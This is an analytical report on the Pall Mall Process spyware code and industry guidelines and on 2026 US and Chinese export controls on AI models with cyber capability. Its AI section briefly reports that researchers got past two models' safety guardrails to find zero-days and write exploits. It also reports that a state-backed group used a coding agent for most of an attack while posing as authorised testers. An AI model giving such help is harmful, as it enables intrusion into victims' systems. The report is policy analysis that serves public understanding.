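Britain and France based the code on existing practice. They sent governments a survey, which required foreign ministries to consult other ministries and agencies. In autumn 2024 they also held a public consultation. RUSI reports that the consultation drew 73 responses, divided roughly equally between the public sector, industry and civil society. The two governments took as their model the Montreux Document, a non-binding statement by governments about private military companies, which led to a separate code that binds member companies.

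States launched *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) at the second conference, in Paris on 3 and 4 April 2025. Under each of its four pillars, supporting states "commit to" several broad aims and list practices for achieving them. Of the 47 practices, 17 begin with "exploring" opportunities to do something. A government could claim to have explored an opportunity after one meeting. Other practices apply only "as appropriate", "where relevant" or "to the extent possible".

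### The four pillars

The accountability pillar mainly concerns states as regulators and buyers. Under it, licensing officials should consider whether a buyer might use a tool for internal repression or serious human rights abuses, and should limit exports to a specific end user and a defined lawful purpose. If officials applied the end-user limit strictly, a vendor could not export through a reseller such as InReach without naming the agency that would use the spyware. Governments should also assess the security standards of the vendors they buy from and those vendors' respect for human rights.

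The code's wording is weaker on consequences for vendors. States undertake only to explore opportunities to exclude irresponsible vendors from public contracts, and to identify ways to prosecute or sanction offenders "where appropriate". *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse*, by Freedom House, an American group that monitors political freedom, still counts the provisions on penalties and exclusion among the code's strengths. It cites American sanctions and the 2023 executive order as models, but those measures were binding and much stronger than anything the code requires.

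The precision pillar concerns how governments use the tools. States should restrict them to necessary and lawful purposes, such as investigating serious crime, and ensure that their use does not violate human rights. These are among the code's firmest practices. However, governments are to test each operation against "nationally determined principles", which "could include" proportionality and necessity but need not. Freedom House criticises this vagueness and notes that the code mentions internal repression but not governments that pursue exiled critics. The pillar also covers sharing national practice to discourage "strategic relocation" (the Atlantic Council calls this jurisdiction hopping), but here too states promise only to explore opportunities.

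Under the oversight pillar, governments should record how they authorise each use, ensure that a court, legislature or other independent body can review it, and give that body adequate resources "as far as possible". The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 155 technology companies, had asked for well-resourced oversight in its comments on the draft. It had also asked for incident records, a system for notifying targets and whistleblower programmes, but none of these three appears in the final text. Just Security's *One Step Forward?* objects that oversight "may", rather than must, incorporate lawfulness, necessity and proportionality. The objection is fair because human rights law already requires states to act lawfully.

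The oversight pillar also covers people who learn to hack in government service. Herpig and Paulus had criticised the declaration for ignoring them, citing Project Raven, in which former employees of the US National Security Agency worked for a hacking unit of the United Arab Emirates. In the code, states again commit only to exploring measures to discourage such work.

Transparency covers what governments disclose about flaws, vendors and their own rules. Under the code, states should define a process for deciding what to do about a flaw they discover, such as whether to tell the product's maker or keep it secret for their own use. The code would allow a process that nearly always favours secrecy. States should also explore "Know Your Vendor" and "Know Your Customer" rules for their suppliers, and ways to publish the procedures they follow when buying intrusion tools, but they do not have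 to publish the purchases. The United States supports the code, yet ICE could decline to name the spyware it had approved without departing from the code's wording.

### One purchase under the code

Suppose the police in a state that supports the code want a tool to read messages on suspects' phones. Before inviting bids, the government should specify which agencies may buy such tools. If only the national police may buy them, a city force cannot invite bids of its own.

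Two companies then bid, one of which makes spyware that Citizen Lab has found on journalists' phones. The other is a reseller that will not say who makes its product. The police should assess both companies' security and human rights records, so a low price should no longer be enough to win. A government that had introduced "Know Your Vendor" rules could demand the name of the reseller's supplier, and one with an exclusion process could reject the spyware maker. A government that had only explored these measures might still choose either company.

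The police decide to buy from a third company, based in another supporting state. That state's licensing authority should name the police as the end user and give the lawful purpose, such as investigating organised crime. It should also consider whether the police might pass the tool to someone else. If the intelligence service later asked to borrow the tool, the police would have to treat that as a new use outside the licence.

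An officer who wants to infect a suspect's phone should have to explain why this is necessary and obtain a recorded authorisation, which an independent body can later review. Operators should have regular training in the law and in how the tool works. If they target a journalist unlawfully, the journalist should have access to a remedy.

These steps would make abuse harder to hide within the government, but the police would still not have to obtain the vendor's logs for an independent reviewer, tell the journalist that they infected her phone, or cancel the contract if someone misused the tool. The code would not have settled the dispute between Paragon and Italy over whether anyone had used Graphite against Francesco Cancellato, because settling it depended on access to the system's records.

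### What counts as irresponsible

All four pillars depend on the difference between responsible and irresponsible use. The 2024 declaration treated three faults separately: threats to human rights or the stability of cyberspace, breaches of international law, and a lack of safeguards. The code combines them in one sentence, which defines use as irresponsible if it threatens human rights or the stability of cyberspace "without appropriate safeguards and oversight in place" or in a way inconsistent with international law or UN norms. A government could therefore argue that use which threatens human rights is responsible if a judge approved it and it broke no international rule. The code weakens that argument in its next sentence, which says that nobody should use CCICs to violate human rights.

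*Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Paulus, 2025) discusses surveillance that is legal under national law but violates international human rights standards. The code's instruction that states show "due regard to domestic law where relevant" does not resolve this conflict. Paulus mentions Shires's alternative, which distinguishes intrusion with permission from intrusion without it. Like the American licence exception, this would separate penetration testing from spying. It would not help with the hardest cases, in which police infect the phone of a drug trafficker or a journalist, because neither target gives permission.

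### The case for soft law

The negotiators produced the code 14 months after the Lancaster House conference. Wassenaar members took four years to fix their intrusion software controls, and the United States took several more years to apply them. Because the code is not legally binding, no parliament had to ratify it. The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand* describes delegations proposing tracked changes to a shared text before deciding whether to endorse it. The code did not need consensus, so a government that disliked the final text could stay out but could not block the others.

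Soft law also allowed states that buy spyware, and may have misused it, to take part. Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland, all of which have had spyware scandals, endorsed the code. RUSI had already described the presence of such countries as a political win. These states would presumably have been less willing to sign a treaty that exposed their police and intelligence services to legal claims.

Supporters also see the code as a common starting point for national policy. Katharina Sommer of the security company NCC Group told AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, that it gives states a framework for discussing the issue at home and writing the code's provisions into national law. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports Paulus as saying that the drafting started new debates within governments. Both accounts are useful evidence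 from people close to the talks, but they concern discussions, not changes in how agencies buy or use spyware.

The realistic alternative may have been no agreement. Paulus thinks conflict between Western states and Russia and China makes substantial progress at the United Nations unlikely. She favours starting with a small group of like-minded states, whose commitments could become politically binding over time if they came to expect one another to comply. According to the Czech magazine Computertrends' *Británie a Francie představily první pravidla pro firmy obchodující s hackerskými nástroji*, the French foreign ministry later defended the guidelines for industry on similar grounds, arguing that they are voluntary but not optional.

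### The charge of normalisation

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, says the Process makes spyware seem normal. She told Panagiotopoulos that it moves governments from "a denialism of use to an embrace of use" and anticipates further use. In her June 2026 policy paper, she argues that some uses may be inherently incompatible with European states' human rights obligations, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *The Human Rights Center and European Digital Rights Held a Brussels Press* (2026). If she is right, better authorisation procedures could not make those uses acceptable.

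An article in Just Security adds that governments that had once avoided admitting they used spyware were now endorsing a text that accepts a legitimate state market for it and ignores earlier calls for a ban or moratorium. It also objects to the term "irresponsible use", which it says states have adopted in arms control when unwilling to accept binding rules. It recommends allowing spyware only as a last resort, under strict judicial control, and requiring vendors to build human rights protections into their products. Even so, the article calls the code real progress and urges states to treat it as a minimum.

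NSO Group gave the critics a good example in January 2026, when it published a "transparency report" that cited its contribution to the Pall Mall Process as evidence of responsible governance. According to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*, French and British officials said they had not invited NSO. A British official added that answering a consultation was neither participation nor a sign of compliance. But NSO could still use the association in its publicity, because anyone could submit a response.

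Paulus sees a more practical danger in the code's definition of proliferation as "uncontrolled dissemination", under which a carefully licensed sale to a country that has never owned spyware would not count. Yet each new buyer increases the chance of abuse, and a government that behaves responsibly today may lose the next election to one that does not. New customers also give vendors more money to develop tools.

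The best reply to the charge of normalisation is that states were buying these tools long before the Process began, and refusing to discuss their use would not have stopped them. Ellison's figure of at least 80 buyers predates the declaration, and the later British estimate of about 100 does not show that the Process encouraged anyone to buy. Testing the charge would require evidence that governments started buying spyware, or used it more freely, because the code made doing so respectable. So far, critics have shown how that could happen, and that one vendor tried to benefit.

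The code does not cover tools that governments build themselves. Herpig and Paulus blame government contracts for sustaining the industry, noting that Hacking Team's exceeded €40 million. They recommend that states develop their own tools, share them only with trusted partners and use them responsibly. This would take money away from vendors, but a government's promises under the code about buying and using CCICs would not apply to the tools it built.

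### No penalty for ignoring the code

States that support the code "intend to regularly review progress", but the code sets no deadlines or reporting duties and creates no body to hear complaints. Even Wassenaar members have to report to one another. Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that without an accountability mechanism, the code "becomes a mere declaration of intent" with hardly any political consequences.

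She also doubts that many governments would accept such a mechanism, especially those whose armed forces and intelligence agencies have fewer resources and consider commercial tools important to national security. Britain and France therefore rely on cooperation. They hold quarterly workshops for supporting governments and intend to monitor progress, according to Panagiotopoulos. This approach keeps reluctant states involved, but it leaves governments with no agreed way to respond if a state ignores the code.

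As a first step, Paulus proposes gathering information. Academics and civil society groups would track violations and progress, while governments would publish national reports and answer a standard survey. Outsiders could check some commitments fairly easily, such as whether a state had issued export guidance or set up an exclusion process. They would find it much harder to check whether officials had properly authorised each hacking operation, because those records are usually secret. Even with good information, she considers it extremely unlikely that these like-minded states would publicly accuse or sanction one another, and expects civil society to do most of the naming and shaming.

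Some campaigners want binding rules as well. ARTICLE 19's *Letter to EU Institutions on the Paragon Case* (June 2025) called for the EU to complement the Pall Mall Process with "red lines" based on its Charter of Fundamental Rights. EU legislation could bind member states whether or not they support the code, but it would not govern how police forces outside the EU use the spyware they buy.

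## 2025 to 2026: who signed, who stayed out, and the guidelines for industry

Support for the code of practice grew for about six months and then levelled off. The French Foreign Ministry's *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025) counted 21 supporting governments at the launch on 4 April 2025. Romania, the United States, Finland and South Korea joined within three weeks. Latvia followed, and Belgium became the 27th supporter in October 2025, according to the UK government's log of changes. The total was still 27 at the third Pall Mall conference in November 2026. No equivalent count exists for the 2024 declaration, which lists only who was represented.

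The November conference produced a second text, guidelines for companies in the market. In *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, Martin (2026) reported that 43 countries sent representatives and that 14 governments endorsed the guidelines on 11 November.

### The 14 endorsers

The Greek news site Dnews names the 14 endorsing countries as Austria, the Bahamas, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. All but the Bahamas and Costa Rica already supported the code. Of the code's 27 supporters, 15 did not endorse the guidelines: Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ghana, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Kosovo, Latvia, Moldova, Romania, Slovenia, South Korea and Sweden. In total, 29 countries attended the conference without endorsing the guidelines, but that figure includes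 some that had never supported the code.

Martin found no explanation for why the 15 held back. Some may need more time. Six of the code's 27 supporters, including the United States, joined after its launch, so more governments could still endorse the guidelines. The absentees are not necessarily the governments most attached to spyware. Of the four supporters with known spyware scandals, Hungary and Greece held back, but Poland and Italy endorsed the guidelines. Denmark, Finland and Sweden also held back.

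### Hosts, buyers and places of abuse

The table sorts some of the states that matter most to the market by their role in it. A dash means only that the role is less well documented for that state.

| State | Vendors or related companies | Purchases | Abuse or suspected abuse | Code | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Owners of Paragon and Candiru | ICE's contract with Paragon | – | Yes | Yes |
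| Italy | Hacking Team, now Memento Labs | Graphite | Journalists hacked, customer unproven | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | FinFisher, until 2022 | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Luxembourg | Parts of vendors' corporate structures | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Poland | – | Pegasus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | Parts of vendors' corporate structures | – | – | Yes | No |
| Greece | Intellexa | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hungary | – | – | Yes | Yes | No |
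| Cyprus | InReach, WiSpear | – | – | No | No |
| Israel | NSO, Candiru, QuaDream | – | – | No | No |
| India | Appin | – | Malicious software on five phones, type unproven | No | No |
| Spain | – | – | Pegasus attacks on Catalan politicians and activists | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | Attack on Ahmed Mansoor | No | No |
| Bangladesh | – | SpearHead van | – | No | No |

Israel is the most important country outside the Process. India is also outside it, and more than half of the entities in the 2024 Mythical Beasts dataset have ties to Israeli or Indian vendors. However, some of those entities are investors and subsidiaries in countries that did join, and the American owners of Candiru and Paragon are subject to American law.

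None of the three main absentees seems to have explained its decision publicly. Panagiotopoulos calls the absence of Israel and India unsurprising to some extent. Israel has a large industry to protect and its own licensing system, so it may see little benefit in making promises to other governments about sales it already licenses. But Italy and Germany endorsed both texts even though they have also hosted well-known vendors, so hosting an industry cannot fully explain the absences.

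India's government may be reluctant to discuss its own use of spyware. The chief justice said it did not cooperate with the Supreme Court's inquiry into Pegasus. The code asks supporters to prepare, "where relevant", a national position on responsible government use. India does take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members do not promise to prepare such a position.

Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that Spain's absence was "striking". Spain is an EU member and a Wassenaar participant, and it put data-retention systems on its national control list when Wassenaar members could not agree to control them, so it seems unlikely that Spain is indifferent to surveillance exports. The Catalan cases may have made the government wary of discussing how states use these tools, but that is a guess.

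### A small group or a wide one

Paulus thinks the organisers were right to start small. She says earlier initiatives in cyber diplomacy gathered many states but produced few results, whereas Britain and France set out to assemble like-minded governments around a narrow problem. The group is small, but it includes the United States, which has great influence over vendors, as well as countries that host vendors and countries whose agencies have abused their products. Six of the G7 countries endorsed the guidelines, but Canada is on neither list.

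The argument for wide membership is that a vendor needs only one lenient country to avoid strict rules. Several countries that vendors have used are missing from the UK government's lists of supporters. Eight EU members never supported the code: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Lithuania, Malta, Portugal and Spain. The intermediaries in the FinFisher and QuaDream cases were based in Bulgaria and Cyprus. Diplomatic sources told Panagiotopoulos that a commitment from every EU member would send a strong signal.

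Many countries that buy these tools have not supported the code either. Roughly 100 countries are thought to have the tools, and even if every supporter of the code were among them, nearly three-quarters would have made no commitments under it.

Wide membership also matters for legitimacy. Martin recalls that some participants had accused Britain and France of trying to restrict other states' access to hacking tools while championing their own spyware industries. The code partly addresses this accusation by warning that export controls should not impose "undue market restrictions" on states. A government that cannot build its own tools may still suspect that "responsible" means allied with the sellers. It is more likely to accept a rule it helped to write.

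The guidelines are weak evidence that a small group of governments can agree to more than a large one. They attracted about half as many governments as the code and are just as voluntary. But the organisers did get a text on company behaviour, which the 2025 conference had failed to produce, and they did not have to wait for 29 other delegations to accept it.

Britain and France are now trying to add members while keeping the early group together. They have held events in the Western Balkans, Southeast Asia and Latin America, and planned a workshop in Africa for autumn 2026. Which states they recruit will probably matter more than how many. Israel's support would change more than that of ten states without a spyware industry, because Israeli officials license the exports of so many vendors.

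### How the guidelines were drafted

Work on the guidelines began with a private consultation that ran from 20 November to 22 December 2025. Respondents had to register to receive the questionnaire, and the UK government's *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices* (2025) warned that answering it would not make them members of the initiative or guarantee them a later role. Cyber Exchange's *NCSC invite cyber industry to share views* (2025) relayed an invitation to vulnerability researchers, exploit developers and others in the offensive cyber sector.

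The organisers received 68 responses, of which 27, or about 40%, came from private companies in the United States, Europe and the Middle East, compared with roughly a third in the consultation on the code. According to a summary that Panagiotopoulos saw, respondents stressed customer vetting, supplier checks and clear information about who really owns a business. The responses also showed that companies applied these practices unevenly, depending on their size, maturity and commitment. The firms that answered had volunteered to discuss responsible conduct, so practice across the whole market is probably worse.

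Diplomatic sources said the Process would not consult companies that were under sanctions, restricted for irresponsible conduct or facing legal proceedings in participating states. This makes it harder for a vendor such as NSO Group to repair its reputation by associating with the Process, but it also means the drafters heard less from the vendors whose conduct most needs to change.

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the former UN special rapporteur who has accused the Process of normalising spyware, complained in July 2026 that the drafting was moving very quickly without substantively involving human rights experts or civil society. Activists are often the targets of spyware, yet she said the organisers always seemed to bring them in at the last minute. The diplomats attributed the short deadlines to international demand for swift action. Allison Pytlak, who directs the cyber programme at the Stimson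 Center, a Washington think tank, viewed the outcome more favourably. She told Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, that earlier drafts leaned more heavily on national security and proliferation, and that the negotiations moved the text towards a better balance with human rights.

### What companies should do

The guidelines have four pillars: compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management, and monitoring of compliance. They apply to businesses that develop, sell or finance CCICs and, according to Dnews, also cover suppliers, intermediaries, resellers and investors. Export controls usually reach a narrower group. Investors, for example, don't ship anything abroad, so they wouldn't apply for an export licence.

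Before a sale, a company should comply with export controls, assess the risks, check the buyer's identity and real owners, and consider whether the buyer might use the product for unlawful surveillance. The contract should forbid the buyer from reselling or transferring the product without approval. After delivery, the company should limit access by technical means, monitor who can use the capability, investigate complaints, and report possible illegal activity to the authorities.

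In the sale of the surveillance van to Bangladesh, these steps would have required the Cypriot manufacturer to ask who owned Toru Group, the supposedly Swiss intermediary, and to approve its resale of the van to a named Bangladeshi agency. Toru would have had its own duties as a reseller. But both companies apparently wanted to obscure the arrangement, and voluntary guidelines do little to deter a seller who is deliberately hiding the buyer. They are more likely to help a company that wants to avoid bad customers and would like a respectable reason to ask awkward questions.

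The most demanding guideline, as Martin reports it, is that companies should halt sales and support when serious misuse is a "credible risk". Dnews describes the trigger more narrowly, as the discovery of serious abuse or credible indications of illegal use. The difference would matter to a vendor considering its first sale to a police force with a record of spying on journalists, because a credible risk exists before the contract, whereas indications that the force has misused the product can appear only afterwards. In both versions, the vendor decides whether the trigger has been met and loses income if it stops.

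Ending support penalizes the customer because phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware depends on. If a police force stops receiving new exploits, its tool will work on fewer and fewer devices. But this happens gradually, and Memento Labs' customer could still misuse an outdated version of the company's malware.

The text asks companies to "consider" remedies for victims of human rights abuses, so a vendor that considered compensation and decided against it would still comply. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which governments endorsed in 2011, go further by stating that a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one.

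The French foreign ministry also said that the guidelines do not call into question uses that states consider legitimate for national security, defence, fighting organised crime or cyber security. The assurance presumably made the text easier to endorse, but it also gives customers an easy answer to a vendor's questions. A government that spies on an opposition politician can say it considers the operation a matter of national security.

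### What civil society did not get

Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Starks that civil society groups had asked for more transparency, stronger due diligence and mandatory kill switches, which would let vendors disable their products remotely. If Memento Labs had built a kill switch into the old version of its malware, it could have shut the customer out at once instead of waiting for the exploits to fail.

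Police and intelligence agencies have reason to dislike a kill switch, since a foreign company, or an attacker who took over the switch, could end an investigation without warning. These risks may be worth accepting for a tool that can read everything on a person's phone. But a kill switch would stop abuse only if the vendor knew about it and was willing to act, so journalists whose phones are hacked would also need the transparency that campaigners requested. Krapiva said Access Now would keep working with the Process despite these gaps.

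Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, was more critical. She saw little evidence that spyware companies meet even their minimum responsibilities under the UN principles, and said the guidelines were not enough to hold the industry to account. She called for notification and remedy for victims, checks along the whole supply chain, clear limits on use, binding conditions in public contracts and, eventually, enforceable law.

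### Implementation and pressure from buyers

Like the code, the guidelines carry no penalties. Besides holding quarterly workshops, the French and British governments promised in April 2025 to "track progress", but nineteen months later there was still no shared way to do so. Pytlak told Starks that countries were taking steps at home, but that there was no clear and coherent way to track those steps and no real mechanism for feedback or reporting. In November, delegates spent much of their time on this problem, and implementation of the code and guidelines is next on the agenda. Pytlak thinks the Process will need to show results soon to keep its support.

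Those results would be hard to measure even with regular reports, because so much of the market is hidden. Roberts and colleagues describe the lack of shared public knowledge about brokers and resellers as a significant hurdle for the Process. If a government reported excluding irresponsible vendors from public contracts, outsiders would still not know whether the same products had returned through a reseller.

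According to Martin, the governments that buy these tools and license their export are expected to press vendors to follow the guidelines. A government can give voluntary guidelines legal force by writing them into its contracts. For example, it could require a vendor to name its owners, accept audits and stop serving any customer that misuses the product. If the vendor refused, the government could cancel the contract. This needs no treaty or new law, and a vendor would notice the loss of a large customer sooner than it would notice criticism.

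President Trump authorised a programme of private cyber operations in August 2026, which gave the United States an early chance to apply the Pall Mall guidelines. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* explains that companies may act only with government approval and oversight, and that the justice and homeland security departments had 60 days to set the vetting requirements. Those departments could make the guidelines a condition of entry, but there is no public sign that they have done so.

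Governments can use their purchasing to put pressure only on vendors that want their business. A company that sells mainly to governments outside the group can ignore that pressure, and the vendors with the worst customers probably depend least on contracts with Germany or Japan. Binding law would apply to companies based in the states that adopted it, whoever their customers were. But it would take longer, and a government that would not endorse voluntary guidelines seems unlikely to accept compulsory ones.

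European governments have been more willing to impose binding penalties on companies that work for their rivals. In March 2026, EU member states froze the assets of one Iranian and two Chinese companies over cyber operations and banned two individuals linked to the Chinese firms from entering the EU. None of the five sells spyware to European police forces. The French Foreign Ministry's *Cybersécurité* (2026) presented these sanctions as a way to constrain the private hacking industry and also promised further work on the Pall Mall Process.

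### What the conference said about AI

AI's effect on the Process was a key topic in November, according to Starks. The French foreign ministry said participants would continue their work as AI, "the growing automation of certain functions" and new business models raised further questions. Neither account describes a commitment on AI models, so the discussion seems to have raised AI as a subject for later meetings.

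Some of the guidelines would suit an AI company better than they suit a spyware vendor. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see customers' requests, investigate suspicious ones and close an account within minutes, whereas a spyware vendor may have handed over a complete system that runs in a police building. When OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users in June 2026, it in effect halted sales and support as the guidelines recommend, although it acted over suspected copying of its models rather than hacking.

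The same guidelines would do almost nothing about an open-weight model, because its developer has no customer list to check and cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. The guidelines also do not seem to settle whether AI developers count as part of the market. The British Foreign Office says they offer clarity to businesses "both within and peripherally to the industry". That could include a company whose general-purpose model is good at finding software flaws, but such a company could just as reasonably conclude that the guidelines were meant for others.

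## 2026: the first export controls on AI models with cyber capability

While Pall Mall participants were still discussing what to do about AI, the United States and China turned to export law. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Four months later, China published draft controls on large AI models and on AI for hacking. Both governments acted unilaterally, and they defined what they were controlling very differently.

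### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The United States had tried to control AI models once before. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a control list entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of advanced models. The threshold was 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) during training, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would have refused licences by default for all but a short list of allies.

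The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule. According to National Law Review, it issued a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule, but never published the document needed to remove the text. Entry 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations in July 2026, and officials could in principle revive it without notice. But the entry covered only the transfer of model weights, not the use of a model over the internet, and whether it applied did not depend on the model's ability to hack.

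### The letters of June 2026

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. BIS does not have to publish such letters or ask for comments on them. When it used one in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China, the only public record was Nvidia's report to investors.

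According to public reports cited by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, an American company prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. A user who bypassed them could reportedly use the models to find zero-days and write working exploits.

The letter gave two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
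- The Export Administration Regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. An online service may have a customer's email address, payment details and internet address, which often indicate a country but do not reveal citizenship. These details would not distinguish a Canadian engineer in a Boston office, whom the letter restricted, from an American colleague, whom it did not.

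A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply the model to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5. On the same day, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners. According to National Law Review, OpenAI reportedly agreed to let the American government approve certain customers.

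On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had allowed both models to return. Fable 5 returned that day with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later in the month. The government never published either letter in the Federal Register, so other developers had no official text explaining what would trigger another letter.

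### Is online access an export?

A customer who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the agency's website. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

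The letter's other legal problems concern its scope. Under American export rules, information counts as "technology" only if it is required to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not identify an item for which Mythos or Fable was required. The military-intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered foreign persons everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for applying that concern to every foreign person.

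The government might argue that BIS was controlling what the models can produce rather than AI models in general, a narrower theory that Mayer Brown also considers. This theory fits the stated danger better, but it fits poorly with the Wassenaar text because exploits themselves are not listed items. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the first letter, arguing in part that it exceeds the government's legal authority.

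### The arguments over the restriction

Officials had reason to worry about AI-assisted hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported with high confidence that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code against about 30 companies and government bodies, and estimated that the tool had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In May 2026, Google's researchers described an exploit that a criminal group was preparing to use on a large scale against a zero-day in a widely used administration tool. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) explains that the researchers inferred AI's involvement from the code's textbook formatting and invented severity score, which suggests but does not prove that AI was used. The first attack also predates Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so neither case shows that these two models were uniquely dangerous.

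In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Michael Aaron Cody argues that they were not. He objects that the letter did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had completed it more often.

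The difference may matter more than Cody allows. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* describes running Mythos Preview on more than 50 of the internet company's own code repositories. Other leading models found many of the same flaws, but they tended to stop after describing one. Mythos Preview combined several minor flaws into a working attack, ran its own test code, and revised the code when it failed. On this evidence, the models differed less in finding flaws than in exploiting them, the ability that worried the government. However, Cloudflare did not test Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and it had access to Mythos Preview through an Anthropic programme for defenders.

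Cody's other main objection is based on that programme, also called Project Glasswing, which had already identified more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Switching the models off therefore also took a tool away from the people repairing those flaws. Anthropic said the method that alarmed the government amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. If so, the request that prompted the letter was one a company's own security team might make every day.

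Offensive and defensive use differ in whether the computer's owner has given permission, which Cody overlooks in concluding that there is no real difference between them. But a model usually cannot check whether permission was given. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 claimed to be a security company doing authorised testing, and the hacker who broke into Mexican government agencies claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty.

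The strongest point in the government's favour is that one letter could stop the models' use everywhere within hours, because Anthropic ran them on its own servers. The threat also seems to have led to additional safeguards within three weeks, without a treaty or a technical definition.

Other governments noticed how easily it worked. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, both the economies that rely on American AI and the American companies that supply it would suffer. A government that shares his worry has a reason to prefer models it can download, and most of the leading downloadable models are Chinese.

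### China's thresholds for large models

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an article on the revised catalogue by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17.

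The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. But Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*) that it was "more than routine maintenance". He noted that Beijing had chosen industries where China has a growing advantage. Both could be partly right, since the draft combines entries that protect valuable technology with entries about security. ChinaTalk puts the thresholds for large models mainly in the first group and the entries on hacking in the second.

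A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights.
- It has "global leading capability", which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture designs and methods for more efficient training. Separate entries cover models trained on data that China classes as "core" or "important". The Straits Times describes the important-data test and the parameter threshold as joint conditions, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as independent, a reading that better fits their detailed account of the exemptions.

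The first two thresholds can give very different results. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its network for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13, or 2.4 × 10^25, operations. The model meets the parameter threshold but reaches only about a quarter of the compute threshold. The largest Chinese models are close to this example. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, found no released Chinese model above 10^26 operations in October 2026, and put the largest training run at roughly 2 × 10^25. Four models passed 2 trillion parameters,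 including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

A developer could avoid the control by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters. The ranking is harder to avoid, but it is also harder to apply because the draft names no ranking body and a place in the top ten could be based on overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency. Ranks also change when other companies release better models, so a model that fell from tenth to eleventh could leave the control with no change in its ability to write exploits.

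### Online access, local deployment and publication

The ministry answered questions about the draft in a text reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Its test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Suppose a Chinese company has an unpublished model with 3 trillion parameters, and a bank in Brazil wants to use it:

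1. If the bank sends requests to the model over the internet, the company exports no controlled model technology and needs no licence.
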